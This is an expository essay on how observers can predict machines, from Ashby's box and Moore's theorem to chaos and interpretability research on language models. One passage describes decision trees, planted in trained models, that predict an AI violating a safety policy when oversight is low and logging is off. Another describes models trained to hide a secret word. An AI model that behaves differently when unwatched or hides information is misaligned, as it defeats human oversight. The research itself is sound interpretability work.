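The experimenter may never be able to fill the empty cell, which requires trying β at *g*. The box showed *g* at the start, but no recorded transition leads back to it. Ashby called a state inaccessible if no input can bring it back. One of his examples is an enemy mine of a new type that explodes when someone tests it. An animal that learns is similar, because nothing the experimenter does will make it naive again. A psychologist can start again with another animal of the same species, and an engineer can use another copy of the machine, if there is one and the copies are alike.

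If a cell does contain different letters, the experimenter can look for a missing variable, as with Ashby's pendulum, or forecast averages instead of single steps. The experimenter can also add the past to the record. Ashby described visiting a friend whose dog ran to a corner and cringed whenever a car went by. Ashby could not explain this, but the friend knew that a car had run the dog over six months earlier. An observer who could see the trace the accident left in the dog's brain could predict the behavior without knowing about the accident. The passer-by in the square likewise counts presses since the last flash because he cannot see the lamp's counter. Ashby concluded that memory is partly a relation between a system and an observer, who uses the past to make up for what he cannot see. But an observer who cannot see inside the system does not know how much of the past to include.

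### Different mechanisms with the same behaviour

An observer cannot identify a machine's mechanism from its protocol, the record of its inputs and outputs, even when that record is complete and regular. Ashby cited Claude Shannon's proof that indefinitely many different relay circuits can produce any given behaviour. Even a single object can have several wiring diagrams, depending on what the observer studies. A radio's electrical connections differ from its mechanical ones because an insulator joins two parts mechanically while separating them electrically.

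This matters to a forecaster only if the possible mechanisms, having responded alike so far, would respond differently to some input that the machine will receive. Fields (2012), in *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem*, gives the example of a Geiger counter that typically shows three counts a second both one metre from a cobalt source and two metres from a caesium source four times as strong. An observer with only the counter cannot tell which source is there. However, radiation from a small source weakens with the square of the distance, so if the observer steps back a metre, the reading should fall to a quarter of its value for the cobalt but only to four ninths for the caesium.

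### Why no finite experiment identifies an unknown machine

In *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), the American mathematician Edward Moore proved that no finite experiment can identify a wholly unknown machine among all deterministic machines with a finite number of states. For any such machine and any finite experiment on it, other machines would have given the same results but would respond differently to some further test. This is true even if the experimenter has many identical copies of the machine.

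Observation can set a lower limit on the number of a machine's states but never an upper one, as Fields puts it. A lamp that flashes at every third press of its button must have at least three states, but it could have any larger number. Even if it has flashed this way for a million presses, it might contain an extra counter that switches it off for good after the millionth. Another million presses would reveal that counter, but not one that runs to a billion.

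Fields adds that an observer can still build a model and test it, because Moore's theorem undermines only the assumption that the model is complete. A forecaster can also give a high probability to an outcome without being certain of it. After a million regular presses, it is reasonable to expect another regular flash, but only given the belief that people seldom fit street lamps with delayed switches. The record alone cannot justify that expectation, since a lamp with a delayed switch could have produced the same record.

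### An experiment that destroys information

Moore also studied observers who have a machine's complete table and want to find out which state it was in when they started. He showed that this can be impossible even if every state behaves differently from every other. Calude and Calude (2002), in *Automata*, describe the machine that he used, which has four states, two inputs and an output of 0 or 1. In the following version, the inputs are buttons and the output is a light:

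| State | Light | Next state after button 0 | Next state after button 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | off | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | off | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | on | 2 | 2 |

An observer who finds the light off knows that the machine is in state 1, 2 or 3. If the observer presses button 0 and the light comes on, the machine started in state 1 or state 3. It is now in state 4 either way, so no later test can show which one it started in. If the observer presses button 1 instead and the light stays off, the machine started in state 1 or state 2 and is now in state 3. Pressing either button first can erase a difference that the other would have revealed. With two copies of the machine in the same state, the observer could press a different button on each and always identify the starting state.

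Calude and Calude compare this to the uncertainty principle in physics, where measuring a particle's position disturbs its velocity. They warn that the comparison has limits. Anyone could open Moore's machine and read its state, but in quantum mechanics we cannot assume that a particle has a definite hidden state of this kind.

The loss matters to an investigator who wants to know what condition a machine was in before an accident, but much less to a forecaster, who needs to know the present state rather than the original one. In Moore's machine, a single press always reveals the present state. Suppose the light is off and the observer presses button 0. If the light comes on, the machine is now in state 4, and if it stays off, the machine is in state 1. The observer can then forecast every later response.

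This also works for larger machines, though it may take longer. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Automata, experiments with* gives a limit of *r*(*r* − 1)/2 inputs to bring a known machine with *r* states into a known state if it could have started in any of them. For 1,000 states, the limit is 499,500 inputs, but fewer than 50 are enough for almost all machines of that size with two outputs.

### Trivial and non-trivial machines

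The physicist Heinz von Foerster distinguished machines without memory, which he called trivial, from machines with memory, which he called non-trivial. A trivial machine always gives the same output for the same input. One example in *Understanding Understanding* (von Foerster, 2003) replaces A with B, B with C, C with D and D with A, so an observer can learn everything it does in four trials. A non-trivial machine has an inner state that changes with every operation, so the same letter may produce B now and D later. Von Foerster held that an outside observer cannot work out even a fairly small machine of this kind, because there are too many possibilities.

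It is easy to count them. A machine with *n* states and *m* inputs has a table with *nm* entries, one for each pair of state and input. Each entry specifies one of *n* next states and one of *k* outputs, so there are *nk* ways to fill it. The number of possible tables is therefore

(*nk*)<sup>*nm*</sup>

| States, with two inputs and two outputs | Possible tables |
|---|---|
| 1 (no memory) | 4 |
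| 2 | 256 |
| 4 | 16,777,216 |
| 10 | about 10<sup>26</sup> |

These totals include duplicates, since renaming the states changes the table but not the behaviour. Four states can be named in 24 ways, so the 16.8 million tables describe roughly 700,000 different machines, some of which also behave alike.

Ashby built a small aluminium box with two switches and two lamps, known as the Ashby Box, to demonstrate the problem. Stuart Umpleby recalls in *Anecdotes* (2013) that one of the switches also changed the configuration inside, and that Ashby spent many hours at his kitchen table trying to work out his own machine. Von Foerster tells a story about what was probably the same box, since he gives it four inputs, four outputs and four inner states. Ashby asked some graduate students to find out how it worked by the next morning. At six o'clock they were still there, "pale and green", and Ashby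 told them there were 10<sup>126</sup> possibilities.

The formula gives a much smaller number for a machine of that size, 16<sup>16</sup> or about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup>. Checking every table at a rate of one per microsecond would still take more than half a million years, and von Foerster used a calculation of this sort to argue that the task is hopeless. The argument is weak because a single observation can rule out a large share of the tables, so nobody has to check them one at a time.

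According to *Frictions*, Ashby finished an earlier device in 1954 that had four switches, four lamps, a plugboard and a crank. Each turn of the crank copied the current lamp pattern into the memory, then set a new pattern that depended on the memory, the switches and the plugboard wiring. There are 16 switch settings and 16 lamp patterns, so a table of the next pattern for each combination has 256 entries, and there are about 10<sup>308</sup> ways to fill it. Yet an experimenter who can see all four lamps only needs to observe 256 transitions, provided that every pattern can be reached, because the lamps show the machine's state. If two lamps are covered, the same switch setting and visible pattern can lead to different results, and the experimenter has to work from the machine's history instead.

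*Mind and Machine* also points out that joining trivial machines can produce a non-trivial one. The plugboard in the 1954 device is trivial, since the same combination of switches and memory always produces the same pattern. The device as a whole has a memory only because its last output becomes part of its next input.

### The combination lock

Machines are hardest to learn about from the outside when a rare response appears only after a long sequence of inputs. Suppose a lock has four buttons and opens after a particular sequence of 20 presses. Any mistake sends it back to the beginning, and it gives no sign of progress until it opens. There are 4<sup>20</sup> (about 1.1 trillion) possible codes. An observer pressing ten buttons a second might need about 3,500 years to find the right code, even if every press completed an untried one.

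The lock is a simple machine with 21 states, one for each number of correct presses from 0 to 20. Anyone who knows the code can write out the lock's table in a few minutes. Doubling the length of the code adds only 20 states but squares the number of codes. Moore used machines of this kind to show that the length of the experiment needed to identify a machine can grow exponentially with its number of states.

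The observer learns almost nothing from each failed attempt, because it rules out one code in a trillion. Ashby's procedure does not help much either. In the protocol, the lock stays shut whatever anyone does, so the observer sees no irregularity that would prompt a search for hidden variables. By the measures of average loss in the previous section, the lock is also almost perfectly predictable to someone who expects random presses, but their forecast fails when somebody who knows the code enters it.

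### When the number of states has a known limit

Moore's theorem about unknown machines holds only if there is no limit on how many states the machine might have. He proved that a finite experiment can identify a machine if the experimenter knows the maximum number of states and can move the machine from any state to any other.

The method is simplest if the experimenter can reset the machine. Any two distinguishable states of a machine with *r* states respond differently to some sequence of at most *r* − 1 inputs, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics. Two machines with *n* states each can be treated as one machine with 2*n* states, so any difference in their responses appears within 2*n* − 1 inputs. For four states and two inputs, the experimenter can try all 128 sequences of seven inputs, resetting the machine before each one. These 896 presses are enough to choose between the 16.8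 million tables. For the lock, the same method would require all sequences of 41 presses, which is no improvement on guessing the code.

Inspectors often have a design and want to check whether a machine follows it. Vasilevskii (1973), in *Failure Diagnosis of Automata*, and Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, each found a systematic way to do this. For the lamp in the square, the inspector can find out where the counter was by pressing twice. If it was at 0, neither press makes the lamp flash. If it was at 1, the second press does, and if it was at 2, the first does.

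In each test, the inspector resets the lamp, moves the counter to one of its three values, either presses or waits one second, and then presses twice to determine the counter's new value. Testing both inputs at all three values takes six tests. If the lamp passes all six and has no more than three states, it follows its design exactly.

If the lamp might have one more hidden state than the design, the inspector must add every possible input before the final two presses, which doubles the number of tests to 12. Each further state doubles it again, so ten extra states require 6,144 tests, and 40 require about 6.6 trillion. The guarantee therefore depends on a limit on the number of hidden states, which the inspector must get from something other than the tests, such as the size of the lamp's memory chip.

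### Learning a machine by asking questions

Dana Angluin's *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (1987) gives an algorithm for an observer who starts without the machine's design. The observer asks two types of question. In a membership query, the observer resets the machine, enters a sequence and sees the result. In an equivalence query, the observer shows a complete guess at the machine's table to a teacher, who confirms it or supplies a counterexample, a sequence for which the guess is wrong.

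The algorithm groups input sequences by the responses that can follow them. With the lamp, no presses and three presses lead to the same later responses, so the algorithm treats them as the same state. After two presses, the next one produces a flash, so two presses must lead to a different state. Once every input from every known state leads to a known state, the algorithm has a full table and submits it to the teacher. Each counterexample reveals at least one state that the algorithm had missed.

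For a machine with *n* states and *k* inputs, the algorithm needs at most *n* equivalence queries. The number of membership queries grows in proportion to *kcn*², where *c* is the length of the longest counterexample. For the lock, Angluin's bound is about 44,000 membership queries if no counterexample is longer than the code.

This is far below 1.1 trillion because the teacher reveals a sequence that opens the lock. The algorithm's natural first guess is a lock that never opens, and only such a sequence can be a counterexample. Observers of real machines seldom have such a teacher. They can test their guess on random inputs instead, but passing these tests only shows that the guess is usually right for inputs of that kind, and random presses would almost certainly never open the lock. They can also use the tests of Vasilevskii and Chow, but the number of tests grows exponentially with the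 number of extra states.

### Why most machines are easier than this

The combination lock is a worst case, and such cases are rare. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics notes that no algorithm can identify every machine whose number of states is unknown, but that a large share of these machines can be identified.

Results about "almost all" machines concern tables filled in at random, which few useful machines resemble. People usually build machines from repeated parts that follow short rules. A clock that shows hours, minutes and seconds has 43,200 states in a twelve-hour cycle, yet someone who watches it for a few minutes can guess the whole table, because they have seen clocks before and expect this one to go on in the same way. That expectation is usually correct, though it would be wrong about a clock with an alarm set for three o'clock. It is least safe when the builder had a reason to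 hide something, as a locksmith does.

An observer may also be able to forecast what a machine will do without identifying the machine. Von Foerster pointed out that a machine often settles into a stable pattern when its output becomes its next input. If someone keeps pressing the square-root key on a calculator, almost any starting number soon leads to 1. Repeatedly taking fourth or tenth roots also leads to 1, so the observer cannot tell from the result which operation produced it but can still forecast the next number. Any deterministic machine with *n* states must likewise start repeating itself within *n* steps if its input stays constant.

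Control does not necessarily require a complete table either. *Learning the Ashby Box* (Cretu, 2019) specifies a learning algorithm for controlling boxes like the one Ashby's students could not work out. The algorithm builds rules from its interactions with the box and revises them as it goes. But an observer who can forecast a machine may still be unable to control it. Ashby found that many wirings of his 1954 device gave an operator little or no power to produce a chosen lamp pattern.

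### Machines that look random

Some machines are hard to predict on inputs in general, not just on one hidden sequence. Kearns and Valiant (1989), in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, proved that no efficient algorithm can learn all small finite-state machines from examples of their behaviour, or even forecast them all noticeably better than by guessing, if it cannot choose the inputs. The proof assumes that certain cryptographic problems, such as factoring large numbers, are hard. Most cryptographers believe they are hard for ordinary computers, but a large quantum computer could factor large numbers efficiently.

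The limit applies to an observer who only watches. An observer who can also reset the machine and choose its inputs can use Angluin's algorithm to learn efficiently how to forecast it well on examples of the same kind. For such machines, being able to experiment can help the observer more than any feasible amount of extra computing power.

Other machines also remain unpredictable after experiments. *How to Construct Random Functions* (Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, 1986) showed how to build a pseudorandom function, which takes an input and a secret key and produces an output that looks random. An observer without the key can choose as many inputs as time allows and study the outputs, but still cannot forecast the output for a new input noticeably better than by guessing. The construction works if secure pseudorandom generators exist.

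A pseudorandom function with a fixed key always gives the same output for the same input, so it is a trivial machine in von Foerster's sense. His claim that all trivial machines are predictable holds only if the observer has time to try every input. A machine with four possible inputs takes four trials, but a function with 128-bit inputs would take about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>. Angluin's algorithm does not help, because a machine that computed the function by reading its input one bit at a time would have too many states for the algorithm to learn in practice.

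For an observer without the key, the best feasible forecast of any one bit from a secure pseudorandom generator is a probability of about one half. This is true even if the observer has read all of the generator's code, which may be only a page long. Someone who also has the key, which can be as short as 128 bits, can forecast every output exactly.

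## Does seeing inside a machine make it predictable?

An observer can learn the combination lock's code in minutes by opening it and reading the mechanism, but might need thousands of years if they can only press the buttons. Looking inside most machines helps less than this, and how much it helps depends on why the machine was opaque.

Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguishes three sources of opacity in systems such as spam filters, fraud detectors and credit scoring. A company or a state may keep the workings secret, the observer may lack the technical skill to read them, or a machine-learning system may have a scale and form that no person can follow. A court can order a bank to disclose its scoring program, and a customer who cannot read the program can hire an expert who can. But if the program is a large neural network, the expert may have full access to it and still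 be unable to predict how it will score next month's applications.

### Opaque to whom, and when

The essay *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* treats Burrell's opacity of scale as a variant of an older idea that the philosopher Paul Humphreys developed for computer simulations. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent does not then know every element of the process that matters for knowledge. The process is essentially opaque if the agent's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

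Opacity in this sense is relative to an observer and a moment, just as predictability is. The lamp's counter, for example, is opaque to the passer-by only until he sees a flash. A paraphrase on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) emphasizes that the person responsible for a decision cannot survey the steps from input to output soon enough. A clerk could check a simulated storm by hand, but the work would take centuries, too long to help forecast the real one.

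Philosophers disagree about whether any computation is opaque to every human. Humphreys thought some are, because a modern simulation takes more steps than anyone could go through. *Epistemic opacity, confirmation holism and technical debt* instead blames developers for neglecting good software engineering and leaving behind code that is hard to maintain. This view has some merit, because a programmer who knows that a module sorts a list does not need to follow its million comparisons. Greif quotes an earlier formulation by Humphreys, in which transparency is the ability to decompose a process into modular steps. But modular design suits programs that people write, and nobody writes the numbers inside a trained neural network or arranges them into labelled modules; nor does training arrange them that way.

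Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning is independent of the observer's limitations, so a more skilled observer would not remove it. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, finds Humphreys's definition too narrow and defines opacity as the degree of difficulty people have in knowing and understanding why a method's results arise. This definition suits forecasting best, since someone who has checked every step for one input may not know what a different input would produce.

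### What the weights leave out

A neural network computes by multiplying and adding numbers, with a few simple operations in between, such as replacing negative results with zero. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, which training sets. A tiny network with two inputs, *x* and *y*, might work like this:

*a* = max(0, *x* + *y*)

*b* = max(0, *x* + *y* − 1)

output = *a* − 2*b*

Working through the four cases where each input is 0 or 1 shows that the output is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. This rule describes what the numbers in the formulas do together, and no single number represents it. An observer who knows the rule can predict the output without doing the arithmetic, but only when the inputs are 0 or 1. If both inputs are 2, then *a* is 4, *b* is 3 and the output is −2, which an observer couldn't predict from the rule.

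A forecaster needs a description of the machine that is short enough to use, and some machines may not have one. A small language model has about two billion weights, which would take 63 years to read at one a second, and far too many possible inputs to try. An observer with all the weights and a computer can find the output for any one input, but only by running the network, and may learn little about the next input. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) notes that neither users nor engineers can currently survey in real time the steps behind a language model's output.

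A reader can predict a small decision tree's answer by following its branches. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) uses trees that take ten facts about a situation and answer yes or no. In one illustration, the answer is whether an AI will violate a safety policy. If oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is 90 out of 100, the reader checks that oversight is low, that logging is off and that the risk is above 70, and reaches the answer yes. The reader can also see which changes could matter. Switching logging on would lead down another branch, but changing the user's trust score would have no effect because the tree never uses it.

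Zhong and colleagues then trained copies of a two-billion-weight language model to imitate such trees, and kept the copies that agreed with their tree more than 95% of the time. Each of these copies therefore behaves almost identically to its tree, but nobody can find the rule by reading the copy's weights, though anyone can trace it in the tree.

### Clear and sealed price models

Experimenters can test whether seeing inside a machine helps people predict it by asking them to forecast its output before seeing it. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), a preregistered experiment of this kind, withheld the AI's decision during all 20 test trials so that participants could not read off the answer.

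*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known work of this kind and predates today's language models. It describes four experiments, with 3,800 participants in total, on a model that estimated apartment prices in New York. The model multiplied each feature by a fixed amount, such as $1,000 for each square foot and $350,000 for each bathroom, and added up the results. Some participants saw these amounts, while others saw only the estimate, and the model used either two features or eight. The two versions' rounded estimates agreed on all but one of the test apartments, so almost the only difference was how the researchers presented the model.

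In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who could see how the two-feature model worked forecast its estimates best. Those who could see how the eight-feature model worked did worst, even compared with people whose model was hidden.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also tested whether people would catch the model's mistakes. One test apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high. People who could see inside the model corrected this estimate less than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, gave the same result. In the third, 1,000 people wrote down their own price before they saw the model's, and the difference disappeared. It reappeared in the fourth, with 800 people, but not among participants who read a warning about the apartment's unusual layout. The figures probably distracted people from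 the apartment itself.

People who could not see inside the model predicted its estimate for the odd apartment less accurately than people who could, although they judged the apartment's price better. Their forecasts of the estimate were too low, apparently because they assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout.

Some researchers, such as Cynthia Rudin, argue that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. Readable models can be nearly as accurate. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), the best opaque model had an AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for a readable model that adds up one curve per feature. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. But no readable model can yet replace a large language model, so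 researchers have built tools for examining what happens inside large language models.

### Instruments for reading networks

Zhong and colleagues tested several of these instruments on 720 of their trained networks. Each forecaster combined two other language models. It received a network's answers to ten cases and predicted the network's answers to 90 more. Some forecasters also received the output of one instrument. Relevance patching estimates how much each part of the input contributes to an answer. A sparse autoencoder splits the network's internal activity into features that researchers can label, and circuit tracing maps how such features affect one another. Some of the networks had also learned to give a reason with each answer, either the true one or a false one that cited irrelevant facts.

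| What the forecaster had besides ten answers | No training in giving reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The network's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| Knowledge that the rule is a tree | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

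Relevance patching added four to six percentage points, and the other two instruments gave no reliable improvement. The last row comes from a simple program that never looks inside the network. It finds decision trees that fit the ten answers and combines their predictions by vote. Knowing only what kind of rule to look for helped about half as much as the best instrument in most cases, and almost as much when the network's stated reasons were false.

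No method worked well on complicated rules. When the rule was a decision tree that applied four questions to each case, relevance patching reached 60.8%, compared with 57.2% for a forecaster with only the ten answers. Relevance patching was much better at showing which facts the tree used than at helping the forecaster find the exact thresholds. Zhong and colleagues' analysis suggests that the other instruments did worse because they mostly show which facts the network has represented, whether or not its answer depends on them.

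A planted rule may differ from the habits that a model picks up in ordinary training, so Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected examples of those habits. In one example, the language model Gemma 3 was explaining a short program that returns a random number, and it gave the range as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 attempts. The program's two settings had the misleading names "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma 3 made the mistake only once in 30 attempts.

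The forecaster in this study, Claude Opus 4.8, read such a conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the chance that the edit would change the behaviour substantially. It could also consult one of three instruments, including a sparse autoencoder and a tool that describes the model's internal activity in plain language. On 1,294 edits to Gemma's prompts, none of the instruments helped. In every setting Karvonen and colleagues tried, AUC changed by between −0.012 and +0.004, too little to distinguish from zero. The instruments usually detected both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but rarely the link between them. For edits that did change the behaviour, the plain-language tool's output gave a cause only 0.6% of the time.

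Similar instruments had clearly helped in earlier tests, where researchers trained a model to hide something, such as a secret word. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted secret stands out inside the model because nothing in the conversation explains it. But the cause of a natural habit is usually in the conversation, where a forecaster can read it without any instrument.

They did not allow instruments that alter the model's internal activity, because using them would come close to running the experiment the forecaster was supposed to predict, so their result covers only instruments that read that activity. It also shows that Ashby's approach to the sealed box is still strong, because anyone who can run Gemma can rename the settings and see what happens.

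### Reasons that models give for themselves

Language models can also put their reasons into words. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether these help a forecaster. They asked 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and collected an answer and an explanation. Five other models then predicted the answer for a similar patient who differed in one or two respects, first without the explanation and then with it. The measure was the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

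(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Across 7,000 pairs of questions, explanations raised the accuracy of forecasts by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model, which closed 11% to 36.5% of the gap to perfect accuracy. Part of that gap cannot be closed because models do not always answer the same question the same way. For Qwen3-32B, explanations closed 35.6% of the gap, and a forecaster who always knew the model's most likely answer would have closed only 77.8%.

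Little of this gain seems to come from inside the model. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The share fell only from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family, and by even less for the other families. Most of the benefit therefore came from reading a sensible argument for the answer, whichever model wrote it. The rest is consistent with some self-knowledge, and Mayne and colleagues regard it as evidence of privileged access.

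Between 6% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five forecasters to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men instead of swerving into four women. Its explanation was that, with the numbers equal, it would avoid active measures. With the men and women swapped, it swerved.

A model's explanations of its own answers may help people predict it less than they help other language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to variations on yes-or-no questions. Their accuracy was 61.4% without explanations and 63.4% with them, a difference that chance could easily produce on 700 questions. Yet their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Among language models given the same task, weak forecasters improved by about 30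 percentage points and stronger ones by about 15.

Explanations helped people most when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question, and misled people when they included a persuasive but irrelevant detail. Zhong and colleagues found the same contrast in their planted networks, where true reasons improved forecasts more than any instrument did, and false reasons made forecasts worse than having no reasons did. A user who reads a single explanation cannot be sure whether it is helpful or misleading. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that explanations, like answers, can vary from run to run, so a single one is weak evidence of how the model works.

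### Can a forecaster do without understanding?

Some argue that prediction doesn't require understanding. Physicists have long relied on simulations whose steps nobody could follow in practice, and an assessor program can learn when a language model will be right without looking inside the model. The experiments on natural habits support this view, since a forecaster given only the conversation did as well as one with instruments.

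The opposing view is that such forecasts hold only while conditions stay the same. For example, someone who had recorded the tiny network's outputs for years, with only 0 and 1 as inputs, would have a perfect record but no warning of the −2.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, compared the two approaches directly. They wanted to predict whether a language model's answer was correct, using five tasks and changing the conditions in two ways for each. The statistical method used the model's confidence, meaning the probability that it gave to its own output. The other method checked the mechanism, in three steps:

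1. On familiar questions that the model gets right, the researchers find where it stores a key intermediate result, such as whether a price lies within a given range.
2. They run the model on a new question and copy what it has stored in that place into its work on a familiar question.
3. If the answer to the familiar question changes as the mechanism implies, the model is probably using its usual method on the new question, so its answer there is probably correct.

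On familiar questions about who receives something in a sentence, confidence had an AUC of 0.94 and the mechanism check 0.999. With names from another language, the AUC fell to 0.77 for confidence but only to 0.997 for the check. When a price question used liras instead of dollars, it fell from 0.79 to 0.63 for confidence and from 0.91 to 0.86 for the check. The check was the best method under 8 of the 10 changes. In one of the exceptions, with longer prompts, confidence had an AUC of 0.93 and the check 0.86.

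This is good evidence that knowing a mechanism makes forecasts more reliable, but someone must already have worked out the mechanism. On an exam covering many subjects, where researchers know the mechanism only in rough outline, the check did slightly worse than confidence on familiar questions (0.79 against 0.81). The forecaster must also run the model on the new question first, so the method judges an answer that already exists.

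Evidence from inside a machine can also help an observer who does not understand the mechanism. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) trained 270 small networks to classify strings of brackets. Patterns inside a network showed which rule it was likely to follow on unfamiliar strings, even when the network did not rely on those patterns to apply the rule. But a forecaster has to learn from past cases which pattern goes with which rule, and the link may not hold for networks of a different kind.

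A forecaster can currently predict a language model's behavior on ordinary inputs better by running experiments than by reading its weights. Looking inside a machine helps most when it contains something that ordinary inputs would not reveal, such as a planted secret or the code of a lock, or when somebody has found a mechanism and can check that it is still operating.

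## Can a fully known machine still be unpredictable?

An observer who knows a machine's rules exactly can still fail to predict what it will do, because knowing the rules doesn't mean knowing everything that follows from them. Machines often surprised Turing for this reason, and he admitted that his calculations were hasty. He might assume that two voltages in a circuit were equal, forget that he had only assumed it, and then find that the experiment came out differently. Turing thought that some critics of the idea of thinking machines claimed a machine can never surprise us because they wrongly believed that anyone who learns a fact immediately sees all its consequences.

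Turing would have avoided those surprises by working more carefully. But careful work is not enough for an observer who cannot measure the machine's state precisely, cannot finish the calculation in time, or wants one method that works for every possible program.

### Chaos and the forecast horizon

In a chaotic machine, small errors about the state grow until they swamp the forecast. The standard example is the logistic map, which began as a simple model of animal populations. Its state is a number *x* between 0 and 1, and its rule is

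next *x* = *r* × *x* × (1 − *x*)

where *r* sets the rate of growth. At *r* = 4 the map is chaotic. Suppose that *x* is really 0.3, but an observer measures it as 0.300001 and then applies the rule perfectly.

| Step | True value | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300000 | 0.300001 |
| 10 | 0.0434 | 0.0430 |
| 15 | 0.177 | 0.151 |
| 18 | 0.106 | 0.002 |
| 20 | 0.942 | 0.033 |

The reason is easiest to see if we write *x* as sin²*θ*, for some angle *θ*. The next value is then 4 sin²*θ* cos²*θ*, which equals sin²(2*θ*). Each step therefore doubles the angle and any error in it. The error in *x* is multiplied by a factor between 0 and 4 at each step, depending on *x*, but in the long run it also roughly doubles per step.

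Other chaotic machines have other growth rates. If errors grow by an average factor of *e*<sup>λ</sup> per step, where λ is the machine's Lyapunov exponent, an initial error ε becomes about ε*e*<sup>λ*n*</sup> after *n* steps. The forecast is good enough until this reaches the largest error the observer can tolerate, Δ. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives the forecast horizon:

*n* ≈ (1/λ) × ln(Δ/ε)

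For the logistic map at *r* = 4, λ is ln 2, or about 0.69. With an initial error of one millionth and a tolerance of 0.1, the horizon is ln(100,000)/0.69, or about 17 steps. In the table, the error first passes 0.1 at step 18.

Because of the logarithm, even much better measurement extends the forecast only a little. An instrument a million times more precise adds ln(1,000,000)/0.69, or about 20 steps, and another millionfold improvement adds only 20 more. An observer who accepts twice the error gains one step.

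Whether chaos matters to a forecaster depends on the machine's timescale. The Lyapunov time, 1/λ, is about a millisecond for some chaotic electrical circuits and 4 to 5 million years for the inner solar system. With the same initial error and tolerance as before, the horizon is 11.5 Lyapunov times, or about 12 milliseconds for the circuit and roughly 50 million years for the planets, so an astronomer planning next year's observations can ignore chaos.

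An observer can also assign probabilities to what happens beyond the horizon. From almost any starting value, the logistic map spends about 20% of its steps below 0.1. The observer cannot predict whether step 1,000 will be one of them, but can correctly give it a probability of about 0.2.

The formula assumes some initial error. An observer can copy the state of a digital machine bit for bit, so ε is zero and chaos does not limit how far ahead the observer can forecast. Rounding will make a computer that keeps 16 significant figures drift away from the true logistic map within about 50 steps, but a second computer that starts from the same number and rounds in the same way will match the first forever.

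### Machines with no known shortcut

The logistic map is chaotic, but an observer can predict it without computing every step. If the starting value is sin²(*θ*), each step doubles the angle, so the value after *n* steps is sin²(2<sup>*n*</sup>*θ*). An observer who knows *θ* precisely enough can therefore calculate step 1,000 directly. For some other machines, the observer knows the state exactly but has no such formula.

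The best-known candidate is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all change colour together according to one rule. In an elementary automaton, each cell is black or white, and its next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules. Under rule 30, a cell turns black if exactly one of these statements is true:

- its left neighbour is black
- the cell itself or its right neighbour is black

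Starting from a single black cell, Rule 30 builds a triangle row by row. Stripes form along its left side, but the column down the middle looks like a series of coin tosses. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, reports that the column does not start repeating in its first billion cells, of which 500,025,038 are black. The rule determines the color of every cell, so anyone can find the millionth cell in the column by applying it repeatedly, but this direct method takes about *n*² cell updates to reach the *n*th cell, or about a trillion for the millionth.

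Rule 150, also started from one black cell, does have a shortcut. To find the colour of the *n*th cell in the column next to the middle one, an observer writes *n* in binary and counts the zeros at the end. The cell is black if the count is odd. In binary, a million has 20 digits and ends in six zeros, so the millionth cell is white.

Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no method gets the answer with much less work than running the process. In *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, Wolfram (1985) argues that such processes are common in nature. On this argument, a forecaster can take a shortcut only if its calculations are more sophisticated than the system's. However, some quite simple systems are universal, meaning that with the right starting state they can carry out any computation a computer can. A forecaster is also a physical system, so its calculations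 can't be more sophisticated than those of a universal system.

The argument works for universal systems, but it shows only that some of their starting states lead to long, unavoidable calculations. A universal system may have many other starting states from which its behaviour is easy to forecast. Nobody has proved that rule 30 is universal, and even a proof would not settle what happens from one black cell, as Wolfram points out.

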